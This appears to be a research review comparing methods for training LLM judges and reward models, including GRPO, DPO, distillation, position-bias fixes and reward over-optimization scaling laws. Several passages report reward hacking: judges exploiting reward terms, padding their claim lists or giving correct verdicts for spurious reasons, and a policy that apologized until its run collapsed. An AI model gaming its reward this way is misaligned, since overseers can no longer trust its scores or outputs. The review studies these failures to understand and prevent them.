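A fair test of written reasoning compares a scalar reward model with a generative judge, using the same base model and the same pairs for both. Whitehouse and colleagues made this comparison once. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports four such comparisons, with two base models and two sets of human preference data (HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2).

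| Base model | Training pairs | Test | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | J1 synthetic | Five-benchmark average | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 77.3 | 85.3 |

(The J1 average is higher here than before, apparently because this comparison doesn't require a judge to be right in both orders.)

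The generative judge scored higher in all five comparisons, but its lead was under 3 points in three of them. Huang and colleagues also reported the better of two training variants for their own judge, which slightly favors it. In the J1 comparison, most of the lead comes from a single benchmark, where the generative judge scored 58.5% and the scalar model 51.1%. The paper labels that column RM-Bench, but J1's other published scores suggest that the RM-Bench and JudgeBench labels are swapped. If so, the large lead is on the 350 difficult pairs of JudgeBench, and the two models score almost the same on RM-Bench.

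The scalar models' accuracy depended much more on the base model than the generative judges' did. With HelpSteer2 data, the scalar model built on Llama got 91.8% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, and the one built on Qwen got 61.4%. The generative judges got 77.8% and 80.4% of the same pairs right. This suggests that generative judges are more predictable on new kinds of data, although the Llama scalar model had the highest score.

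Scalar models are sometimes more accurate. In the J1 results for PPE Correctness, DeepSeek's 27B scalar judge scored 66.7% and its 27B generative judge scored 59.8%, with 237,000 training pairs each. Feng and colleagues also found that plain GRPO judges did worse than scalar models. Written reasoning seems to help on average, but only with a suitable base model and training method.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning

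In supervised fine-tuning, a judge learns to reproduce given text, either the label alone or reasoning followed by the label. DPO can train a judge on stored judgements, treating one with the right verdict as preferred to one with the wrong verdict. Online reinforcement learning samples new judgements from the current model throughout training.

J1's training data were made with the same recipe as those of EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO, so Whitehouse and colleagues could compare offline training (DPO) with online training (GRPO). On PPE Correctness, the 8B Llama judge scored 52.8% with DPO and 59.2% with GRPO, compared with 54.7% for the untrained model. The 70B judge scored 70.2% with DPO and 72.9% with GRPO. The online judges also had higher averages across five benchmarks, by 5.6 points at 8B and 1.8 at 70B, although the 70B DPO judge was half a point ahead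 on RewardBench. EvalPlanner asks the judge to plan its evaluation first, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because J1 did about equally well with a similar prompt. Online training looks clearly better for the small model, but the difference for the large one is close to what might appear between two runs of the same method.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report that Qwen3-32B with J1 training scored 17 points higher on PPE Correctness than DeepSeek-GRM, a generative judge fine-tuned on over a million examples before reinforcement learning. But the base models differ, and Qwen3-32B scored 66.5% before any J1 training, already 6.7 points above DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%. J1 training added the other 10.3 points. That is a large gain from 22,000 synthetic pairs, but we can't conclude from the 17-point lead that the method is 17 points better.

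Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They used the JudgeLM training set, 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 had scored two responses from 1 to 10. Their judge also scores both responses, and its reward has four parts:

| Part of the reward | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Correct tags and valid scores | +1 (otherwise −0.5 or −1) |
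| Order | Same winner, or a tie, as in the GPT-4 scores | +2 (otherwise −1.5) |
| Closeness | Both scores exact | +1 |
| | Right order, scores off by at most 2 in total | +0.6 |
| Confidence | Right order, and a gap at least as large as GPT-4's | +0.2 |

Suppose GPT-4 gave the two responses scores of 8 and 6. A judge that also writes 8 and 6 earns the maximum reward of 4.2, and one that writes 9 and 6 earns 3.8. Scores of 3 and 2 earn 3.0 because they are in the right order but far off and too close together. Scores of 6 and 7 put the wrong response first and earn −0.5. This reward contains more information than one based only on the verdict, but it requires absolute scores, which most preference data lack.

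The method made little difference on held-out GPT-4 labels. Qwen2.5 7B agreed with 82.0% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 83.7% after reinforcement learning. On PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 pairs with human labels, its agreement was 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning, and a 3B model's was 70.6% and 77.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved accuracy mostly on new data. About half of the 7B model's gain on PandaLM came from the extra reward terms, closeness and confidence. Without them, agreement was 75.8%, only 2.2 points above supervised fine-tuning, and a difference that small could be chance on a test of this size.

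Think-J also includes a reward for how strongly the judge prefers one response. Huang and colleagues limited this strength to three levels because the model tended to push its scores to the extremes on a finer scale. Evidently, a judge in training can also exploit a reward when the reward covers more than the verdict.

Huang and colleagues designed an offline and an online method. They had DeepSeek-R1 write judgements of 707 difficult and varied pairs, and kept only the short explanation at the end of each. They trained two models on these explanations. The judge reads a pair and writes its reasoning and verdict. The critic is also given a verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. In the offline method, the critic writes a faulty argument for the opposite verdict when the judge gets a pair right, and an argument for the correct verdict when the judge gets it wrong. Each pair therefore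 gives one good and one bad judgement, and the judge is trained on these with a loss that combines supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The online method uses GRPO with a reward for the right verdict, a penalty for bad formatting and the strength term.

The better of the two methods beat supervised training on correct reasoning by 2.3 to 9.3 points on RewardBench, across the two base models and two datasets. Neither method was clearly better than the other, so the scores are no evidence for online over offline training, but they do suggest that a judge benefits from seeing faulty reasoning as well as sound reasoning. Supervised training on labels alone was erratic. With HelpSteer2 data, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 77.4% to 83.5% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 68.8% to 54.6%, barely above guessing.

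### Whether to start from another model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained their RM-R1 judges in two stages. The first was distillation. They gave o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 9,000 pairs with the correct labels, asked for reasoning that justified each label, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the judge to imitate the responses. In the second stage, they trained the judge using GRPO with the reward of +1 or −1, and instructed it in a long prompt to classify each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, the judge solves the problem itself before reading the two answers closely. For a chat question, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them.

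They compared several recipes on Qwen2.5 32B (RMB is a third benchmark for reward models):

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distilled reasoning, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Labels only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distilled reasoning, then labels only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
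| Distilled reasoning, then GRPO | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Training on distilled reasoning for 9,000 pairs did better on average than training on labels alone for the full dataset. Further training on labels alone lost part of that gain, while further training with GRPO added 2 points. The last three methods score almost the same on RewardBench and differ mostly on RMB.

A second ablation tested training without distillation. On RewardBench, the untrained model scored 85.8%, reinforcement learning alone raised that to 89.5%, and adding the two parts of the special prompt raised it to 90.8%. Distilling first and then applying the same training gave 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and the 0.6 from distillation is within the range of chance, although Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Distillation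 helped most clearly on ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning had lowered accuracy from 95.8% to about 92.5% and distillation restored it to 95.3%.

Distillation may matter more for run stability. Chen and colleagues tracked the reward of Qwen2.5 14B during training. With distillation, the reward rose smoothly throughout. Without it, the judge's reasoning grew steadily longer, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. This is some of the most direct evidence on stability for the judging target, and it shows that fixed labels don't guarantee a stable run. However, it is only one comparison, and the two runs also used different reward formulas.

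Chen and colleagues illustrate the gain in quality with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge without distillation preferred a bare list because it was comprehensive and clear. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the other response, which explained each symptom. One of its reasons was that the list included vision loss, which it treated as untypical of the disease, although doctors recognize it as a complication. The verdict matched the label, so in training this judgement would have earned the full reward despite the factual error.

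Developers can also start from a model that has already learned to reason about other tasks. Chen and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They compared the resulting judges with judges trained by their own recipe, which used about 9,000 judging examples. The judges built on DeepSeek's models had a lower average across the three benchmarks at 7B (69.2 against 73.9%), a higher one at 14B (79.6 against 77.8%) and about the same at 32B (81.5 against 81.2%). They did better on RM-Bench at every size and worse on RMB, so training in general reasoning helps a judge in some areas but doesn't replace training on judging examples.

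*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) starts from the same DeepSeek models and applies GRPO with the plain reward of +1 or −1 to about 420,000 pairs, without any example judgements to imitate. The 7B judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose steadily during training. The researchers trained a control on the same pairs and base models, called DirectJudge, which gives its verdict without reasoning.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
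|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| With reasoning, 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| With reasoning, 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

The overall gain is small because losses elsewhere, such as 4 points on hard chat for the larger judge, partly offset a large gain on reasoning questions. A judge can find out which answer to a mathematics problem is right by working through it. Judging taste or tone involves no comparable problem to solve, and a verdict without reasoning is about as good.

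In JudgeLRM, Chen, Hu and colleagues divided PandaLM into five subject areas and estimated what share of the questions in each need reasoning to judge. Where that share was high, supervised fine-tuning helped least and reinforcement learning had its largest lead over it. This trend agrees with the DirectJudge comparison, but five data points are too few for much confidence in it.

### Pointwise and pairwise judges

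Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same pairs of responses. Pairwise judges were more accurate when they saw each pair in only one order, but pointwise judges were more accurate when a pairwise judge had to judge a pair correctly in both orders. Pointwise judges have no position bias, but they can give both responses the same score, which leaves the pair undecided.

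A pairwise judge that reverses its verdict when the responses are swapped is right in one of the two orders, so it gets half credit on the one-order measure. The paper's pointwise scores give no credit for ties. The last column below adds half credit for ties, the expected score from breaking them at random. All figures are percentages on PPE Correctness.

| Judge | Pairwise, mean of both orders | Pairwise, right in both | Verdict reversed | Pointwise | Ties | Pointwise, half credit for ties |
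|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, multitask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

When ties and reversals are counted the same way, the two formats are within 1.5 points of each other, and neither is consistently ahead. They also end up close with repeated sampling. Averaging 32 scores per response breaks most ties, and it raised the pointwise Llama judge from 65.0 to 74.8%, while a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge only from 72.9 to 73.7%. The subset scores for the pointwise average don't quite add up to the published total, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. With a single judgement, pairwise judging picks a winner more often, but a pointwise judge does about as well once it can average several scores.

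Training can also make a pairwise judge more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on PPE Correctness, training on both orders of each pair made little difference by itself: the judge reversed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the responses were swapped, compared with 36.7% for a judge trained on one random order. The J1 reward that requires a correct verdict in both orders lowered this to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%, so the judge became more consistent but no more accurate on average.

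Whitehouse and colleagues also found that their multitask judge scored preferred and rejected responses closer together in the pointwise format, where it cannot compare the two, than in the pairwise format. The concern about low reward variance therefore applies more to pointwise scores.

### More computation per verdict

A generative judge can use more computation at test time by writing longer reasoning or by judging the same pair several times. Sixteen votes per pair raised the accuracy of the 7B judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* from 82.2 to 84.8% on RewardBench, and that of the 32B judge from 91.2 to 91.9%. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample but leaves errors that the judge makes every time, which may be why the stronger judge gained less.

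The researchers also used the judge to pick the best of several responses. A knockout tournament, in which the winners of each round meet in the next, needs seven comparisons for eight candidates. A full round robin compares all 28 pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. On mathematics problems with eight candidates each, the 32B judge's choice was correct 90.0% of the time with the tournament and only slightly more often, 90.3%, with the round robin, which used four times as many comparisons.

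Studies agree less about whether longer reasoning helps. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports higher accuracy at every model size when the judge is allowed to think for longer. Chen and colleagues found the same when they raised RM-R1's reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, but they raised it in training as well, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking at test time. In *JudgeLRM*, however, a small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement with human labels unchanged and slightly worsened the balance between types of error. Huang and colleagues also saw no reliable gain from length. These findings are compatible, because a low limit can cut off a calculation that the judge needs, while a bonus for length rewards padding as much as useful work.

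### Rankings that change with the benchmark

A judge's rank depends heavily on the test. When Chen and colleagues evaluated a JudgeLRM model on RewardBench, it scored 75.2%, while their own 7B judge scored 85.2%. The 7B judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* also scores far above 75% on RewardBench, but on PandaLM it agreed with 72.9% of human labels, compared with 78.3% for the 7B JudgeLRM judge.

An even larger reversal involves Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, it scored 94.3% on RewardBench, 3 points above the 32B reasoning judge. But when both models had to choose the best of 32 candidate answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the scalar model chose a correct answer 55.8% of the time and the reasoning judge 77.4%. Selecting from many candidates is closer to what a reward model does in training than ranking one fixed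 pair, because a single bad answer with an inflated score is enough to make the choice wrong.

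## Diagnostic studies of how judge training fails

A benchmark score measures how often a judge picks the response labelled as better, but not whether it would reach the same verdict if the order of the responses were swapped, or whether its reasons were sound. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such faults in trained judges, then changed the reward or the training data to fix them. A stable training run is little evidence that a judge is free of these faults, and at least one gets worse while the training reward rises.

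### Verdicts that flip on hard pairs

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured order consistency for 11 judges, including some trained by reinforcement learning. The judges were much less consistent on the difficult pairs of JudgeBench than on three tests of chat and summaries. The researchers' interpretation is that when a judge can't tell which answer is right, it guesses, and something irrelevant, such as position, decides the verdict.

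The share of flipped verdicts can understate how often a judge guesses, because two random guesses agree half the time. Before Xu and colleagues trained it further, the existing judge CompassJudger-7B reversed its verdict on 31% of JudgeBench pairs. If all of these reversals came from guessing with even odds, it was guessing on 62% of the pairs.

Developers usually respond by training on both orders of each pair. Xu and colleagues object that training then treats the two versions as unrelated examples. Their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), links them:

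1. Write two prompts for the same pair, one with the better response first (so the correct verdict is A) and one with it second (so the correct verdict is B).
2. Sample 16 judgements from each prompt.
3. Give each judgement 1 point for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or −0.5 for bad formatting.
4. Calculate a local advantage, relative to the 16 judgements from the same prompt, and a global advantage, relative to all 32, and add the two.
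5. Update the model on each judgement together with the prompt that produced it.

Suppose a judge is biased towards the first response, and its formatting is always correct. It is right in 12 of 16 judgements when the better response comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Half of all 32 verdicts are right, so the global advantage is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The local advantage of a correct verdict, calculated within each order, is +0.58 when the better response comes first and +1.73 when it comes second. The totals are +1.58 and +2.73, so training most strongly reinforces the correct verdicts that went against the bias.

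The global advantage matters most when the judge is completely biased, for example when it always picks the first response. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, but the global advantage still does, because half the judge's verdicts across the two prompts are wrong. Yet the global advantage alone barely improved the judge. Xu and colleagues explain that a judgement can be exceptional for the hard order but only average when compared with the many good judgements from the easy order, so training hardly reinforces it.

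They trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension questions. The paper gives the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders and the share judged consistently, from which the other columns follow (all in percent):

| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Verdict reversed | Mean accuracy over both orders |
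|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 19.7 | 31.1 | 64.7 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's judgements | 42.9 | 20.0 | 37.1 | 61.4 |
| DPO, on a larger model's judgements | 46.6 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 62.9 |
| EIS-GRPO, global advantage only | 49.1 | 20.3 | 30.6 | 64.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 66.3 |

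EIS-GRPO had the fewest reversals, even though GRPO on separate examples was trained for twice as many steps. Reversals fell by 12 points, but nearly 5 of those points went to pairs that the judge now gets wrong in both orders. For those pairs, developers no longer have a reversal to show them that the judge is unsure. Mean accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance on 350 pairs. Results were similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the researchers built themselves. Reversals fell from 31.4 to 19.5%, while mean accuracy rose from 53.4 to 54.8%, still close to guessing. The repair therefore improves order consistency, much as J1's consistency reward did, but does little for accuracy.

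The training run was fairly stable. The reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and judgements steadily grew nearly 50% longer. The reward didn't collapse, unlike in the RM-R1 run without distillation. The method seems to need large groups of judgements per pair, since consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9% with 16, 72.5% with 24 and 80.5% with 32. Specializing in reasoning lowered the judge's score by 5.4 points on a test of helpfulness and safety and by 2.3 on long answers to open questions, although a version built on the weaker Qwen2.5 7B improved on both.

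### Solving a problem but misjudging the answers

Some guessing happens because the judge doesn't know the answer. When Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, put the correct answer in the prompt, the models they tested judged about 95% of pairs correctly. But models also misjudge answers to problems they can solve. *S2J* defines the solve-to-judge gap as the probability of a wrong verdict given that the model solves the problem. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models first examined.

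In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find the coordinate sum of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $f(8) = 2$, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5 7B solved the problem correctly, but as a judge it approved the steps of a response that arrived at (2, 2) and criticized the response that arrived at (8, 2).

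Part of the gap may be noise, because the researchers sampled outputs at random. A model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes count as able to solve it and then fail when it has to solve it again as a judge. But Sun and colleagues find that models solve problems less well while judging than when they only have to solve them, so judging itself appears to make solving harder.

Their fix has the judge write its own solution before assessing the two responses and giving a verdict. A correct verdict and a correct solution each earn 0.5. For open-ended prompts with no known answer, a scalar reward model scores the judge's own response and the two given ones. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its response scores closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one. If the scalar model ranks the given pair in the wrong order, no judgement on that pair can earn the second 0.5.

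This changes how training treats lucky verdicts, which are correct even though the judge's solution is wrong. Suppose four judgements cover every combination of right and wrong solutions and verdicts. The reward is 1 if both are right, 0.5 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so the GRPO advantages are +1.41, 0 and −1.41 respectively. The lucky verdict gets no reinforcement, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would give it an advantage of +1.

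Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 pairs with a variant of GRPO and compared the two parts of the reward. PPE Preference is a companion to PPE Correctness that tests agreement with human preferences (all figures in percent):

| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
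| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

The verdict-only reward closed less than half as much of the gap as the combined reward did. Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse on every measure, so practice at solving doesn't by itself improve judging. The combined reward raised accuracy by 3 points over the verdict-only reward, less than the 9-point drop in the gap. The gap was still 32.5% on hard science questions, compared with 12.1% on mathematics.

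Asking an untrained judge to solve the problem first may not help. When Xu and colleagues removed that instruction from CompassJudger's prompt, accuracy on JudgeBench rose by about 3 points for the 7B model but fell by 4 to 5 points for the 14B and 32B models. A small model's solution is probably wrong more often, and a wrong solution can mislead the judge.

### Correct verdicts without good reasons

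A judge can also learn that the longer or better-formatted response usually wins, and then write a plausible justification for choosing it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured this with a rate of "spurious correctness", meaning correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference list of the differences that matter. They first taught Qwen3-8B the format of a judgement by supervised fine-tuning, and then applied GRPO with different rewards:

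| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| + GRPO, verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| + GRPO, verdict plus reasons | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| + GRPO, verdict times reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Under the verdict-only reward, spurious correctness nearly doubled. Accuracy rose slightly on RewardBench but fell on RM-Bench, which contains more stylistic distractions. During training, the verdict reward rose about as high as it did under the full reward, but agreement with the reference reasons steadily declined. This resembles reward hacking, although the labels never changed and no learned reward model was involved.

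The first part of the repair is a structured judgement, in which the judge lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on each criterion and gives a verdict. A large Qwen model wrote the examples for supervised training. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the responses, so that it couldn't invent criteria to favor one of them.

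In the reinforcement-learning stage, a second model compares the judge's claims (its differences and criteria) with the reference list. If the judge makes $M$ claims and the list has $K$ items, only the first $\min(M, K)$ claims count, and each can match at most one item. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the quality of the match between claim $i$ and item $j$, from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference list has three items and the judge makes five claims. The last two claims don't count. If the first three match with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the reward is 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct verdicts can therefore earn different rewards, so a group in which every verdict is right still provides a training signal.

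Both limits on matching were necessary because the judge took advantage when either was missing. Without the limit on the number of claims, it listed 8.1 differences per pair. Without one-to-one matching, a single vague claim could match several items, and spurious correctness rose to 9.4%.

Models wrote the reference lists. The researchers kept a list only if the accompanying verdict agreed with the human label and the quotations were accurate, but neither check proves that the listed differences are the ones that influenced the annotators. The full reward trains on agreement with such lists, so its low rate of spurious correctness is partly expected. The increase in spurious correctness under the verdict-only reward is more informative. It appeared again on pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, where verdict-only training raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.1% but lowered the share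 of reference reasons that the judge found from 68.3 to 54.1%. The full reward reached 77.7% accuracy and found 79.6% of the reasons. HelpSteer3 also supplied some of the training pairs, so this wasn't a test on unfamiliar material.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also used their judge to label data for DPO. The resulting policy did slightly better on two chat benchmarks than policies trained with other reward models, with or without a correction for length. They didn't train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether better reasons caused the improvement.

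### Using the feedback that annotators write

Annotators often explain their preference in a sentence or two, but a reward based only on the verdict ignores the explanation. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that this matters most for subjective tasks. A judge of chat responses first has to choose its criteria, such as accuracy or originality. That choice can decide the verdict, but GRPO doesn't credit it separately.

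Their method replaces the reward with a more detailed target. The judge writes a judgement without seeing the annotator's explanation $z$. The same model then reads that judgement with $z$ added to its input and, at each position, calculates the probabilities it would now assign to the next token. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards these by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big],$$

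where $s_t$ is the input and everything written before position $t$. This is self-distillation, since the model with the explanation teaches the model without it. In a sample of 102 judgements, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of this loss, so much of the training falls where the verdict-only reward offers no separate guidance.

The annotator's explanation can lower or raise the model's uncertainty about the next token. In one judgement, the annotator had written that a response "correctly includes" something, and the model with the explanation gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97 as the next criterion. In a judgement of a story, the judge without the explanation gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but adding the explanation shifted some probability to alternatives such as "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspect that training on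 the first kind of position makes the judge memorize particular wordings, while training on the second preserves a range of relevant criteria. They therefore drop the 70% of positions where the explanation reduces uncertainty (measured as entropy) the most, and train on the rest.

They compared this with Dr. GRPO, using human explanations from HelpSteer3 and a 30B Qwen3 model. These are accuracies on new data, in percent:

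| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

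Written feedback alone made the 30B judge better at subjective comparisons but worse at mathematics and safety, so it didn't improve the judge overall. The overall gain came from selecting positions, and the choice of positions mattered. Dropping 70% at random gave an average of 79.6%, and keeping the positions where uncertainty fell most gave 79.2%. The memorization account is still an interpretation. It fits the finding that judges trained on selected positions used a wider variety of criteria, but the average barely changed when the researchers dropped 30% or 50% of positions and rose mainly at 70%. A single run could produce that jump by chance, although 70% was also the best setting for a 4B model.

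Hong and colleagues also had each judge pick the best of eight creative-writing responses in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the chosen response to a reference response 55.6% of the time when the Dr. GRPO judge picked it, 61.2% with plain self-distillation and 63.2% with selected positions. They didn't train a policy on the judges' verdicts. They tested only models that don't write long reasoning, and they caution that self-distillation can be unstable in models that do.

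### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge may score one response higher than another when scoring them separately, but prefer the other when comparing them side by side. Unlike a preference cycle, which needs at least three responses, this contradiction can arise with only two. It matters to developers who train a judge in one format and use it in the other.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *FairJudge* that such contradictions are common. On their benchmark of about 1,000 examples, pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed 54.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 53.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, so a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent. Their judges can also declare a tie, which gives the two formats another way to disagree.

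They trained a judge from Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to follow explicit criteria. DPO then taught it to prefer judgements that ignore order, length and formatting over judgements swayed by them. In the last stage, the judge assessed the same responses in both formats, and GRPO rewarded groups of judgements that agreed across formats and penalized contradictions. Agreement between formats rose from 60.6% for the starting model to 65.5% for the finished judge, so about a third of cases were still contradictory.

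It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the consistency reward. Yang and colleagues removed each stage in turn but reported only accuracy for the reduced versions. Without the GRPO stage, agreement with PandaLM's human labels fell from 76.8% to 74.5%, so this stage may have helped accuracy a little. The improvement in consistency could also be smaller on other material, because the benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, although the two share no examples.

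## Experiments that optimize responses directly

A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts, or correct ones for poor reasons, may or may not do much harm as a source of rewards. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on the judge's scores and then check the responses another way. Human ratings would be best, but one run can produce over a million responses, so most experiments use a large "gold" model in place of people. The gold model labels the training data, a smaller "proxy" model learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model also scores the policy's responses at intervals. In these experiments, stability mostly means resistance to reward hacking, which shows up as a proxy score that keeps rising while the gold score falls.

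### Early measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design with GPT-3 models. Their gold model was a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized against each proxy with PPO and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely follow

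$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the useful part of the optimization and $\beta$ the damage, and each method has its own values. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is 1.36 at $d = 2.7$, and the gain is gone by $d = 7.4$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79. Larger proxies helped in roughly this way, lowering $\beta$ while hardly changing $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

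More preference data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved them, but training for four passes over the same data made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, though its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. The distance penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not raise the score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

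Suppose that true quality is normally distributed and that the proxy's errors are independent noise with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores would then partly select for responses overrated by chance, but half of every gain would still be real, so the gold score would never fall. Since it does fall, at least some of the errors must be of another kind, such as systematic overrating of responses that the policy can learn to write. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a simple case in which a reward model had come to overrate apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until the run collapsed. Reward hacking made that run unstable too.

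However, optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring of many responses does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which the true reward can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

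Later studies have extended the original curves to other models and rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

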